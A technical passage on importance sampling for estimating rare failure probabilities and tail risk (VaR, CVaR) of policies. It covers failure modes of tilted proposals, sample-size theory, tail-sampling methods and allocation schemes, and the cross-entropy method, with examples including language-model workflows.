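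Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, showed that the recipe can also do worse than plain sampling. In their examples, the variance of the tilted estimator may fall more slowly than that of plain Monte Carlo as the event becomes rarer, or rise, or be infinite. In each example, the rare event can happen in more than one way. The theory keeps only the leading term, which corresponds to the most likely way, so the tilted proposal neglects the others. *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities* restates one of their theorems for a two-sided event like the one above, where the size of a random sum must exceed a limit, and concludes that tilting towards one side performs much worse than direct sampling.

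Neglecting one way of failing can ruin the estimate even if it is less likely than the other. *Efficient large deviation estimation based on importance sampling* (2020) includes a classic example in which an event occurs above 1 or below $-b$, with $b$ greater than 1, so the second side is rarer. Here, the policy fails above $c$ or below $-bc$, and the recipe still gives $N(c,1)$. The far side then adds $e^{c^2}P(Z > (b-1)c)$ to the second moment. If $b$ is below about 2.41, this term grows as $c$ increases. If $b$ is between about 2.41 and 2.73, it shrinks, but more slowly than the variance of plain Monte Carlo.

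These results describe variance, which can make a typical run look worse than it is. Suppose the policy fails above 4 or below $-5$. The variance per draw is 1.4 million, nearly as bad as in the symmetric case. But failures below $-5$ make up only 0.9 percent of the failure probability, so a run that misses them gives an estimate about 1 percent too low, an error few testers would mind. In the symmetric case, the same proposal misses half of the failure probability. The tester cares about how much of that probability a run misses, which the recipe does not show.

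Li and colleagues note that the assumption of a single dominant point is hard to verify in high dimensions. When they searched from different initial guesses for the most likely route to an extreme wave in a simulated fluid, they found additional local optima, which were all less likely than the main one and mattered only at high noise levels. Inspecting a trained neural network policy usually cannot rule out a second kind of failure.

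### Small mismatches in many dimensions

When a scenario consists of many random numbers, a proposal can be slightly wrong about many of them. Suppose a scenario has 1,001 coordinates that are independent and standard normal under the base distribution, and the policy fails when the first coordinate exceeds 4. The tester shifts the mean of the first coordinate to 4, as before. The proposal also shifts the mean of each of the other 1,000 by 0.1, perhaps because the data used to fit it were noisy.

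The importance weight is now a product of 1,001 ratios, and its second moment is also a product because the coordinates are independent. An unnecessary shift of $\delta$ in one coordinate multiplies the second moment by $e^{\delta^2}$. For a shift of 0.1 the factor is only 1.01, but a thousand such factors multiply to about 22,000. The relative variance per draw rises from 4.5 to about 121,000, almost four times that of plain Monte Carlo. An incorrect spread increases the second moment even more. By Sanz-Alonso and Wang's formula, a coordinate with standard deviation $s$ instead of 1 multiplies it by $s^2/\sqrt{2s^2-1}$, which is 1.03 for $s = 0.9$.

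| Irrelevant coordinates | Draws for 10 percent relative error, each shifted by 0.1 | Draws for 10 percent relative error, each with standard deviation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 450 |
| 100 | 1,400 | 9,200 |
| 1,000 | 12 million | $10^{15}$ |

Plain Monte Carlo needs 3.2 million draws in every row.

Papers often describe this as a curse of dimensionality. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2017), in *Importance Sampling: Intrinsic Dimension and Computational Cost*, argue that this means little without a precise definition of dimension, because the estimate gets worse when added coordinates move the two distributions apart. A coordinate that the tester leaves alone has a ratio of exactly 1 and adds no variance to the weights, which is why Cao and Choe could leave 8 million of their simulator's random variables unchanged. Li and colleagues estimated the probability of an extreme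 wave, about $3 \times 10^{-154}$, by shifting the proposal to the most likely route to such a wave. With 10,000 samples, the relative error was about 14 percent whether the simulation used 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 random inputs. Refining the simulation added inputs but hardly changed how well the proposal matched the failures.

The same multiplication happens over time when a tester changes the sampling at every step of an episode, so it especially affects long episodes.

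### Why the usual error is a confident underestimate

The estimator may be unbiased only because of runs that are too rare to see in practice. In the two-sided example, a run of 10,000 draws has a chance of about $6 \times 10^{-12}$ of including a failure on the left. Such a failure has an average weight of about 50 billion, so the run would estimate the failure probability at about 5 million. Multiplying 5 million by $6 \times 10^{-12}$ gives $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, the missing half of the true probability. The other runs give estimates of about half the true probability.

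Milder cases follow the same pattern. A weight $p/q$ is large where $q$ is small compared with $p$, and draws from the proposal seldom land there. Until one does, the estimate lacks that region's contribution and is too low. When one does, the estimate jumps, often far above the true value. The tester calculates the standard error from the same weights, so it is also too low when a run misses the large ones.

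Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, use coin tosses to show that the estimated variance can be small when the actual error is large. They draw the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, reweight the results to represent a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, and estimate the total probability, which is known to be 1. The estimated standard deviation stays fairly small for every sample size up to a million, including sizes at which the actual error is large. They also prove that, for any tolerance, the estimated variance will probably be below it at some sample size that doesn't depend on how badly the two distributions match. That sample size is astronomically large, so the theorem is a warning only in principle, and the coin example is more relevant in practice.

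### How many samples are enough

The theory of sample size compares the proposal with $q^*$, the base distribution conditional on failure. Let $r(x) = q^*(x)/q(x)$, which for a failing scenario is the importance weight divided by $\mu$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from $q^*$ to $q$ is the average of $\log r$ over failures,

$$D = \mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log r(Y)\big], \qquad Y \sim q^* .$$

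Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that about $e^{D}$ samples are both necessary and sufficient, up to the fluctuations of $\log r(Y)$ around its mean. With $N = e^{D+t}$ samples,

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\hat\mu}{\mu} - 1\right| \;\le\; e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P\big(\log r(Y) > D + t/2\big)},$$

and with only $N = e^{D-t}$ samples, for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

$$P\big(\hat\mu \ge (1-\delta)\mu\big) \;\le\; e^{-t/2} + \frac{P\big(\log r(Y) \le D - t/2\big)}{1-\delta}.$$

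The second inequality formalizes the confident underestimate. If $\log r$ varies little and the sample size is well below $e^D$, the estimate is very likely to be too low.

Plain Monte Carlo, where $q = p$, provides a check on the threshold. In this case $r$ equals $1/\mu$ at every failure, so $D = \log(1/\mu)$ and $\log r$ does not fluctuate. The threshold is $e^D = 1/\mu$ samples. It scales with $\mu$ as the direct calculation does, but it is coarse, since a relative error of 10 percent takes $100/\mu$ samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best error bounds.

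Variance depends on a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence of $q^*$ from $q$, written $\chi^2$. This is the relative variance per draw derived earlier, $\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[q^*/q] - 1$. Because it averages $r$ itself and not its logarithm, a few huge ratios can dominate it. Jensen's inequality gives $e^{D} \le 1 + \chi^2$, and the gap can be arbitrarily large. In the coin example, $e^D$ is about 3,700 and $1 + \chi^2$ is about 2.8 million.

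| Policy fails if | Proposal | $e^{D}$ | Relative variance per draw | Usual result of 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X > 4$ | $N(0,1)$, plain Monte Carlo | 31,600 | 31,600 | no failures (73 percent of runs) |
| $X > 4$ | $N(4,1)$ | 4.3 | 4.5 | error of about 2 percent |
| $X > 4$ | $N(4,0.5^2)$ | 2.5 | infinite | error of about 1.4 percent |
| $\lvert X\rvert > 4$ | $N(4,1)$ | 47 million | $10^{15}$ | half the true value |

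The third row supports Sanz-Alonso's (2016) point in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* that a small mean squared error is enough for success but not necessary. The mean squared error can be infinite even when the actual errors are small with overwhelming probability, and in such cases KL divergence is the better guide.

In the last row it is the worse one. A run of 47 million draws reaches the KL threshold but will almost certainly still give half the true value. This is because $\log r$ is about 0.8 for failures on the right and about 35 for failures on the left, and $D$ is the average of the two. A few draws are enough to find the failures on the right, which make up half the failure probability, but finding those on the left takes about $10^{15}$ draws. The theorem allows for this through its fluctuation terms, which are so large here that neither inequality is informative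 near the threshold.

### The exact condition for consistency

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, close the gap that the fluctuations leave. They consider a sequence of problems in which failures may become rarer, or the dimension may grow, while the sample size $N$ changes too. The estimator is *consistent* if $\hat\mu/\mu$ converges to 1 along the sequence. They prove that this happens if and only if

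$$\frac{r(Y)}{N} \to 0 \quad\text{in distribution}, \qquad Y \sim q^* .$$

In other words, a failure drawn at random according to its probability under the base distribution must, with probability approaching 1, have a ratio $r$ that is tiny compared with the number of draws $N$. In the two-sided example, half of all failures have a ratio above $4 \times 10^{14}$, so $N$ must be far larger than that. If the policy instead fails above 4 or below $-5$, 99 percent of failures have a small ratio, and a typical run misses roughly the remaining 1 percent.

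The condition uses $q^*/q$ rather than $p/q$ because the relative estimate $\hat\mu/\mu$ is the average of $r$ over the draws. Comparing $p$ with $q$ over all scenarios can suggest too few draws or too many. For plain Monte Carlo, $p/q$ is 1 everywhere, which would suggest that one draw is enough, but the test needs more than $1/\mu$. For $N(4,1)$ and failures above 4, the KL divergence from $p$ to $q$ is 8, which would suggest about 3,000 draws. The true threshold is about 4 draws, because the huge weights belong to scenarios near zero and below, where the policy never fails.

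Beh and colleagues also show that observing many failures is necessary but not sufficient for the estimator to be consistent. The expected number of failures in the run can grow without limit while the estimator remains inconsistent.

They then study the normal proposal closest to $q^*$ in KL divergence, which matches the mean and variance of the failures. They assume a normal base distribution and a policy that fails beyond a flat boundary, the many-dimensional version of $X > c$. As the boundary moves outwards, $D$ stays bounded and approaches about 0.42, so any sample size that grows, however slowly, gives a consistent estimate. Plain Monte Carlo needs a sample size many times $1/\mu$. They leave open whether failure regions of other shapes allow a similar gain.

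This result assumes that the tester knows the right direction. By their formulas, if the proposal keeps the base distribution's spread and has the best shift length, an error of angle $\beta$ in the direction adds $\tfrac12 m^2\sin^2\beta$ to the KL divergence, where $m$ is the average distance of the failures along the correct direction. Rarer failures require a more accurate direction because $m$ is larger. An error of 26 degrees multiplies $e^D$ by about 5 for a boundary at 4 and by about 37 for a boundary at 6.

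The fitted proposal is also the thin-tailed one with infinite variance. Beh and colleagues show that its weights have hardly any finite moments beyond the mean, and fewer as failures become rarer, whereas every moment is finite under plain Monte Carlo. They conjecture, but have not proved, that plain Monte Carlo may converge faster once $N\mu$ is large, which means that a plain test of the same size would contain many failures. The conjecture concerns the fitted normal proposal, not importance sampling in general. For example, with failures above 4, $N(4,1)$ keeps its 7,000-fold advantage at every sample size. In this example, the conjecture applies only to tests of well over 31,600 runs, and a tester who can run that many has less need of importance sampling.

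## Estimating tail quantiles and tail averages of the loss

The weights that correct an estimate of the failure probability also correct estimates of VaR and CVaR. After $N$ runs, the tester has losses $L_i$ with weights $w_i$, and run $i$ represents a share $w_i/N$ of the base distribution.

To estimate VaR, the tester sorts the losses from worst to mildest and adds up the shares from the worst down. The VaR estimate $\hat v$ is the loss at which the running total first exceeds $\alpha$. The CVaR estimate is the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula with weighted excesses:

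$$\hat C = \hat v + \frac{1}{N\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,(L_i-\hat v)_+ .$$

*Efficient Black-Box Importance Sampling for VaR and CVaR Estimation* (Deo and Murthy, 2021) uses both estimators in this form. Suppose six runs give the losses and weights below, and $\alpha$ is 0.02.

| Loss | Weight $w$ | Share $w/N$ | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.02 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 0.0067 | 0.0100 |
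| 7 | 0.10 | 0.0167 | 0.0267 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.1100 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.2500 | 0.3600 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 0.6333 | 0.9933 |

The running total passes 0.02 at the third row, so the VaR estimate is 7. Only the losses of 12 and 9 exceed it, and their weighted excesses are $5 \times 0.02 = 0.10$ and $2 \times 0.04 = 0.08$. The CVaR estimate is therefore $7 + 0.18/(6 \times 0.02) = 8.5$.

The direction of the count matters because the shares rarely add up to exactly 1. If the last weight were 3.6 instead of 3.8, they would add up to 0.96. Counting up from the mildest loss would then never reach 98 percent, but counting down from the worst loss would still stop at 7. With a proposal aimed at the tail, mild losses get the largest and most erratic weights, and counting down from the worst loss keeps those weights out of the estimate. If the total never exceeds $\alpha$, even at the mildest loss, the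 VaR can't be estimated from the sample, probably because the proposal starts too far into the tail.

Minimizing $t + \frac{1}{N\alpha}\sum w_i(L_i-t)_+$ over $t$ gives the same answer. The expression's slope in $t$ is 1 minus the weighted share of losses above $t$ divided by $\alpha$, so the slope changes sign at the VaR estimate. In the example the expression equals 9.17 at $t=5$, 8.5 at $t=7$ and 9.5 at $t=9$. The tutorial *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks* (Deo and Murthy, 2023) shows that the expression is unbiased for any fixed $t$. But $t$ is chosen to minimize the expression on each sample, so the average of the minima cannot exceed the true CVaR, and the estimate tends to be too low.

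### How precise the two estimates are

For a loss with a continuous density $f$, the error in the VaR estimate comes from the error in the estimated chance of exceeding it. Let $v$ be the true VaR and $\hat S(t)$ the weighted share of losses above $t$. Near $v$ the true exceedance probability falls at rate $f(v)$, so setting $\hat S(\hat v) = \alpha$ gives

$$\hat v - v \;\approx\; \frac{\hat S(v)-\alpha}{f(v)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat v) \;\approx\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_p\big[w\,\mathbf{1}\{L>v\}\big]-\alpha^2}{N f(v)^2}.$$

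When every weight is 1, the numerator becomes $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, as in plain Monte Carlo. The density in the denominator depends only on the policy and the base distribution. If few rollouts under the base distribution have losses near the quantile, a small error in the estimated probability causes a large error in the quantile estimate, whatever the proposal.

The CVaR estimate escapes this problem because $v$ minimizes the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula. The formula is flat there, and an error of $\delta$ in the quantile changes it by only about $f(v)\delta^2/(2\alpha)$. To first order, then, the tester can treat $v$ as known:

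$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat C) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N\alpha^2}\,\mathrm{Var}_q\big(w\,(L-v)_+\big).$$

Deo and Murthy take this formula from a 2010 paper by Sun and Hong.

For a standard normal loss $X$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the VaR is 3.09 and the CVaR is 3.37. With 10,000 plain Monte Carlo runs, the standard error is about 0.09 for VaR and 0.12 for CVaR. Error in the estimated quantile lowers the CVaR estimate by only about 0.015 on average. The table applies both variance formulas to normal proposals with standard deviation 1.

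| Centre of the proposal | Draws for 1 percent error in VaR | Draws for 1 percent error in CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain Monte Carlo) | 92,000 | 127,000 |
| 2 | 810 | 500 |
| 3 | 330 | 125 |
| 3.5 | 330 | 100 |
| 4 | 460 | 123 |
| 5 | 1,900 | 470 |

CVaR is harder to estimate than VaR under plain Monte Carlo but easier with a good proposal, because the proposal can supply as many large losses as the tester wants but cannot change the density at the quantile. The proposal's best centre is about 3.2 for VaR and 3.5 for CVaR.

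Neither formula holds if the quantile falls on a gap between two possible losses. The earlier policy, which loses 100 in 0.5 percent of rollouts and 10 in another 1.5 percent, has such a gap at $\alpha$ = 0.5 percent. Half of all large samples contain slightly too many losses of 100 and give a VaR estimate of 100, while the other half give 10. The CVaR is 100, and its estimate is exactly right in the first case and slightly too low in the second. Because the estimate is never too high, no normal approximation describes its errors. A tester who sees the VaR estimate jump between repeated runs can look for such a gap and try a slightly different $\alpha$.

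### The best proposals and the unknown quantile

The Cauchy-Schwarz argument for failure probabilities applies here with a different loss. For VaR, the quantity that the tester averages is the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{L>v\}$. For CVaR it is the excess $(L-v)_+$. When the scenario determines the loss, the best proposals are therefore

$$q_{\mathrm{VaR}} \propto p\,\mathbf{1}\{L>v\}, \qquad q_{\mathrm{CVaR}} \propto p\,(L-v)_+ .$$

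If repeated runs of one scenario can have different losses, Chen and Choe's rule replaces the excess by $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(L-v)_+^2 \mid X=x]}$.

The best proposal for estimating CVaR is a bad one for VaR because it gives almost no density to losses just above the quantile $v$ and none to losses below it. Its weights are proportional to $1/(L-v)$, which grows without limit as the loss approaches $v$, and the estimated exceedance probability has infinite variance if the loss has positive density at $v$. Even the best VaR proposal is unusable as written, because without any losses below $v$ the running total ends at $\alpha$ and never exceeds it. A tester who wants both estimates from one test needs a proposal that also samples some losses below the quantile.

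Both formulas also contain $v$, which the test is supposed to find. *Combining Retrospective Approximation with Importance Sampling for Optimising Conditional Value at Risk* (Deo, Murthy and Sarker, 2022) describes a harder version of this circularity, in which the tester is also searching for the best decision and each candidate has its own quantile and best proposal.

Testers usually solve this with a pilot run. They make a modest number of runs from a cautious proposal, compute a rough VaR, and use it to build a better proposal for the next runs. Deo and Murthy's tutorial repeats this process in stages, with more samples at each stage. At each stage, the tester samples from the current proposal, solves for the threshold and then updates the proposal. Samples from earlier stages stay in the calculation, each weighted according to the proposal that produced it. The tutorial's method also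 searches over decisions at each stage, but for a fixed policy the tester solves only for the threshold.

The pilot's estimate doesn't have to be accurate, but it should err on the low side. Suppose the tester could sample from the base distribution conditional on $L > \ell$, where a fraction $\alpha'$ of rollouts exceed $\ell$. If $\ell$ is below the true VaR, every weight is $\alpha'$, and the second moment of the weighted excess is $\alpha'$ times that of plain Monte Carlo. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\alpha' = 0.005$, this is a 200-fold reduction, compared with 1,000-fold if $\ell$ equaled the VaR. If $\ell$ is above the VaR, the sample contains no losses between the two, so the running total stops short of $\alpha$ and the tester gets no VaR estimate.

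A plain Monte Carlo pilot needs several times $1/\alpha$ runs to give a useful estimate of the quantile, which is feasible when $\alpha$ is 1 in 100 but not when it is 1 in a million.

### Stretching moderately bad scenarios outward

Deo and Murthy get around the lack of tail samples by drawing ordinary scenarios and pushing them outward. Their method applies to scenarios made up of continuous random numbers $x_1, \dots, x_d$ with a known density $p$. It replaces each coordinate by

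$$T_i(x) = x_i\, r^{\kappa_i(x)}, \qquad \kappa_i(x) = \frac{\log(1+|x_i|)}{\rho\,\max_j \log(1+|x_j|)}, \qquad r = h \log\log(1/\alpha).$$

The constant $\rho$ describes how fast the loss grows with the inputs (1 for roughly linear growth, 2 for quadratic), and $h$ is a tuning constant. The largest coordinate gets the full stretch, and smaller ones get less. For instance, with $\rho = 1$ and $r = 2$, the scenario $(3, 0.5)$ becomes about $(6, 0.61)$.

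The policy runs in the stretched scenario $T(x)$, and the weight is

$$w = \frac{p(T(x))}{p(x)}\,J(x),$$

where $J(x)$ is the factor by which the map expands volume near $x$. The tester needs only to run the policy and evaluate $p$, which is why Deo and Murthy call the method black-box. It involves no search for the most likely failure and no fitting of a proposal family.

The method relies on moderately bad scenarios having coordinates in similar proportions to those of very bad ones. The tutorial illustrates this with two-dimensional normal and Weibull inputs. Scenarios with losses above the 1-in-100 level cluster in the same directions as those with losses above the 1-in-10,000 level, and stretching moves them to where the rarer ones lie. The tester sees a hundred of the more common scenarios for each of the rarer ones.

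For this to hold in general, Deo and Murthy make three main assumptions:

- Very large losses occur only when all the inputs are non-negative and at least one of them is large.
- When all inputs grow by a factor $n$, the loss grows like $n^\rho$, with $\rho$ above zero. Neural networks with the common ReLU activation can satisfy this, as can many optimization problems.
- The inputs have tails that are normal, exponential or of the somewhat heavier Weibull type, and their joint density has a regular shape far from the origin. The tutorial gives a version that also allows heavier tails.

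Under these assumptions, the number of samples importance sampling needs for a given relative error in CVaR grows more slowly than any power of $1/\alpha$. For plain Monte Carlo, it grows at least in proportion to $1/\alpha$, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee holds for any fixed $h$, but it applies only in the limit as $\alpha \to 0$ and does not specify the constants.

In one experiment, the loss was the completion time of a project with seven tasks of random length. At a tail fraction of about 1 in 3,200, the method was as accurate with 1,000 samples as plain Monte Carlo was with about 200,000. In another experiment, on a financial portfolio with ten random inputs, the method had a relative error of 3 to 4 percent with 1,000 samples, and the error did not grow as the tail fraction fell to 1 in 10 million. Plain Monte Carlo needed about 200,000 samples to reach a 3 percent error at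 a tail fraction of 1 in 3,200.

The third loss came from a small neural network that predicts the area of forest fires from weather data. With 517 samples, the method had errors of 4 to 6 percent for CVaR and 7 to 10 percent for VaR, at tail fractions from 1 in 100 down to about 1 in 30,000. Plain Monte Carlo needed about 7,000 samples to reach a 4 percent error in CVaR at a tail fraction of 1 in 100. The inputs followed an assumed distribution, so the experiment tests the sampler but provides little evidence about actual fires.

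Many policies break the second assumption. A loss that only records whether the car crashed, or that is capped, does not keep growing with the inputs. A drone might also fail in moderate gusts that match its natural frequency but fly safely through stronger ones. Stretching would then move most draws past the dangerous range. The weights would still correct for the change of distribution, but the method would lose its promised efficiency. The map also stretches, at least slightly, inputs that have no effect on the loss. With thousands of such inputs, the weights could become as erratic as in the earlier high-dimensional example.

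The tuning constant $h$ needs some care too. In the portfolio experiment the error stayed below 5 percent for any $h$ between 1.5 and 3.5. The tutorial suggests choosing $h$ by minimizing an estimate of the second moment,

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m (L_i-u)_+^2\,w_h(X_i),$$

over $m$ ordinary scenarios, with $u$ near the VaR. Here $w_h(x)$ is the density ratio $p/q$ at $x$ for the stretch constant $h$. This takes no new runs for each candidate $h$. But only scenarios with losses above $u$ contribute, so at a very small tail fraction an ordinary sample may contain none.

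### Tail sampling in risk-averse training

Reinforcement learning first used tail sampling to train policies. To minimize CVaR instead of mean loss, a learner estimates the gradient from the worst fraction $\alpha$ of its rollouts and discards the rest. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor derived such an estimator in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2015) and used it to train a Tetris player. Because the estimator averages over only $\alpha N$ of the $N$ rollouts, they proposed importance sampling for small $\alpha$.

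*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022) quantifies the potential gain from sampling the tail directly. Let $g$ be the contribution of one tail rollout to the gradient, and let $m_2$ be the average of $g^2$ over the tail. Under ordinary sampling, a rollout contributes $g/\alpha$ with probability $\alpha$ and zero otherwise, so the second moment is $m_2/\alpha$. If every rollout came from the tail, each would contribute $g$ and the second moment would be $m_2$. The variance would therefore fall by a factor of at least $1/\alpha$, which is 100 for a 1 percent tail. The paper's sampler approaches this ideal by shifting the conditions of each episode towards ones in which the current policy does badly, but it can only shift conditions that the learner can control in the simulator.

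Deo and Murthy's 2023 tutorial combines the same idea with general optimization methods, updating the proposal as the decision improves. For a portfolio problem with a 1 percent tail, it reports that ordinary sampling took about 8,000 samples to reach a 1 percent relative error, while stretched sampling took about 550.

Importance sampling is harder during training than during evaluation because the policy keeps changing. Deo and colleagues show this with the loss $\theta x_1 + (1-\theta)x_2$. Large losses come mostly from $x_2$ when $\theta$ is 0.2 and mostly from $x_1$ when it is 0.8, so a proposal that suits one value of $\theta$ can fail for the other. An evaluator has the same problem when a developer retrains the policy. The old proposal was built around the old policy's failures, and a small standard error from it is no evidence that it covers the new policy's failures.

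### Choosing which states to query

Some simulators let the tester restart from any state. Bourigault and colleagues rely on this in Tail-Influence Sampling, which uses no importance weights. The tester queries chosen state-action pairs, observes the reward and next state each time, and fits a model of what follows each pair. Working backwards through the fitted model gives the distribution of total returns and hence the CVaR. The tester must decide how to divide $N$ queries among the $G$ pairs.

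The answer depends on how much the randomness at each pair affects the final CVaR. For returns, CVaR is the quantile $q_\alpha$ minus the expected shortfall below it divided by $\alpha$. One observed outcome $W$ at pair $g$ changes the estimated shortfall at every stage where the policy might use that pair. Let $\Xi_g(W)$ be the list of those changes, measured from their averages, and let $r$ hold the effect of each on the shortfall at the start of the episode. The influence of the outcome and the score of the pair are

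$$\phi_g(W) = -\frac1\alpha\, r^{\top}\Xi_g(W), \qquad \sigma_g = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\phi_g(W)^2]} .$$

With $n_g$ queries at pair $g$, the mean squared error of the CVaR estimate is approximately $\sum_g \sigma_g^2/n_g$. Splitting the queries so that $n_g$ is proportional to the pair's score $\sigma_g$ minimizes this error. Survey statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation.

This can differ sharply from querying pairs in proportion to how often the policy visits them. Suppose a one-step episode uses ten pairs equally often. One pair returns 0 with probability 0.1 and 5/9 otherwise, and the other nine each return 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability. All ten have mean 1/2 and variance 1/36. But at $\alpha = 0.1$ the quantile is 1/3, and only the first pair can fall below it. Giving that pair nearly all the queries reduces the mean squared error to about a tenth of its value under an even split.

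The scores are unknown at the start, so the method spends an equal number of pilot queries on every pair, estimates the scores as $\hat\sigma_g$ and divides the remaining queries in the shares

$$\hat w_g = (1-\lambda)\frac{\hat\sigma_g}{\sum_j\hat\sigma_j} + \frac{\lambda}{G}.$$

The second term guarantees each pair a minimum, and the estimate uses only the later queries. For a fixed problem, a pilot that grows like $N^{2/3}$ and a $\lambda$ that shrinks like $N^{-1/4}$ are enough for the error to approach that of a tester who knew the scores. The proof requires the tail cutoff to lie strictly inside the probability mass of one return value, which rules out the kind of gap described earlier.

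Bourigault and colleagues tested the method on CliffWalking, a standard grid problem in which an agent walks to a goal beside a cliff. In the slippery version, the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise sideways, and a fall sends it back to the start. The policy followed a route right next to the cliff. They estimated the average of the worst 10 percent of returns over 20 steps, and could query 149 state-action pairs, including pilot queries. The table gives the mean squared error over 500 repetitions.

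| How the tester spends the budget | Error × 1,000, 50 queries per pair | Error × 1,000, 400 queries per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Equal queries for every pair | 1,683 | 217 |
| Complete rollouts | 65.9 | 7.95 |
| In proportion to estimated visits | 35.8 | 3.19 |
| By influence on the mean return | 27.4 | 2.31 |
| Tail-Influence Sampling | 29.6 | 1.88 |

At the larger budget, the method's squared error was 41 percent lower than that of visit-based allocation and 76 percent lower than that of complete rollouts, so its typical error was about 23 and 51 percent lower. To reach the same accuracy, the method needed 65 to 84 percent as many queries as visit-based allocation and 32 to 45 percent as many as rollouts. At 50 queries per pair, allocation by influence on the mean did slightly better, but the difference was within the noise.

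### When the tail score adds nothing

Bourigault and colleagues prove that the tail score is redundant when imperfect outcomes are rarer than the tail fraction. As noted earlier, CVaR then moves exactly with the mean. If the smallest possible loss is 0, the relation is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[L]}{\alpha}.$$

This formula still holds after small changes in the outcome probabilities. Every pair's influence on CVaR is therefore its influence on the mean divided by $\alpha$, and the two allocations are identical. The proof assumes that the model represents every possible partial return exactly. It also treats any rollout short of the best possible return as a failure, so it does not apply to a policy with frequent small losses and rare large ones.

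The same holds for importance sampling. In this regime the VaR is 0, so the excess over it is the loss itself, and the best proposal for estimating the CVaR is also the best one for estimating the mean.

Tests on language models support this. In one set, each of 50 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark was a separate workflow. The model answered and gave a confidence level, then received prompts to reconsider, challenge or verify its answer, depending on that confidence. The latest answer and confidence defined the state, so the tester could query any of 91 prompts directly. With six calls per workflow and 400 queries per prompt, plain Tail-Influence Sampling had a larger error than equal allocation for two of the six models, 1.38 times as large for Qwen3-4B and 1.77 times as large for GLM-4-32B.

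The problem came from the pilot, which can miss a rare bad outcome at some prompt. That prompt's score is then too low, and it gets too small a share of the main test. An "anchored" version averages the tail-based shares with visit-based ones, so each prompt gets at least half the share that either method would give it. This version had 6 to 9 percent of the error of equal allocation and the lowest error of the practical methods for five of the six models.

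The second set used 50 questions about financial reports from the FinQA dataset, with a loss that grew with the numerical error. Anchored sampling again easily beat equal allocation. With Phi-4-mini it also beat visit-based allocation and complete rollouts at 400 or more queries per prompt, but with Qwen3-4B both beat it. Most importantly, replacing the tail score with the mean score in anchored sampling lowered the estimation error in all 16 comparisons, and in 15 of them by more than the noise. Wrong answers to these questions mostly had a probability below the tail's 10 percent, so the two scores were nearly the same and the mean score was easier to learn. On MMLU-Pro, where wrong answers were more common, the tail score usually did better.

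Bourigault and colleagues suggest computing both sets of shares from the pilot and using the tail score only if half the sum of the absolute differences between them exceeds 0.21. This rule picked the better design, or an equally good one, in 141 of 148 comparisons.

These workflows all limited each response to at most 90 combinations of answer and confidence, and nearly all the tests used tail fractions of 10 or 20 percent. The method changes how many queries each state gets, but not how likely each response is within a state. If a failure depends on a one-in-a-million response to a single prompt, the tester still needs about a million queries of that prompt to expect to see it once.

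## Fitting a proposal through successively harder thresholds

The best proposal is the base distribution conditional on failure, so a tester would ideally learn it from a large sample of failures. But if a policy fails once in 31,600 runs, a pilot of 1,000 runs has a 3 percent chance of containing any failures. Most practical methods therefore start with the worst runs in the pilot, shift the proposal towards them, and repeat with a stricter threshold until failures become common.

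### Exponential tilting

The tester first needs a family of distributions to choose from. Exponential tilting makes a simple one out of the base distribution by multiplying its density by an exponential function of some feature $T(x)$ of the scenario, such as the strength of a gust:

$$q_\theta(x) = p(x)\,e^{\theta T(x)-\kappa(\theta)}, \qquad \kappa(\theta) = \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\theta T(X)}\big].$$

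The constant $\kappa(\theta)$ makes the density integrate to 1. A positive $\theta$ makes scenarios with a large $T$ more likely, and the importance weight is $e^{\kappa(\theta)-\theta T(x)}$. For many common distributions, tilting with $T(x)=x$ changes only a parameter. The standard normal becomes $N(\theta,1)$, so the earlier proposal $N(4,1)$ is the base distribution tilted with $\theta = 4$. An exponential distribution with rate $\beta$ becomes one with rate $\beta-\theta$, as long as $\theta$ is below $\beta$. If a scenario has several inputs, each can have its own $\theta$.

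The large-deviations recipe requires a mathematical description of how the policy fails. Someone testing a trained policy usually doesn't have one, so they must choose $\theta$ from test runs.

### The cross-entropy method

Reuven Rubinstein developed the cross-entropy method in the late 1990s to make this choice. The steps below follow *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005), with $c$ as the loss that counts as a failure.

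1. Draw $N$ scenarios from the current proposal, which at the start is the base distribution, and run the policy in each.
2. Find the loss that the worst fraction $\rho$ of these runs reach, with $\rho$ typically between 1 and 10 percent. Use it as a temporary threshold $c_t$, or use $c$ if it is already higher than $c$.
3. Refit the proposal to the runs at or above $c_t$ by weighted maximum likelihood, which means choosing the $\theta$ that maximizes $\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{L_i \ge c_t\}\log q_\theta(X_i)$. The weights are $w = p/q$ for the proposal that produced the runs.
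4. If $c_t$ is still below $c$, go back to the first step with the new proposal.
5. Once $c_t$ equals $c$, draw a fresh sample from the final proposal and compute the usual importance-sampling estimate.

For a tilted family, the refit chooses the $\theta$ that makes the average of $T$ under the new proposal equal to the weighted average of $T$ over the selected runs. With normal proposals of fixed spread, the new centre is the weighted average of the selected scenarios.

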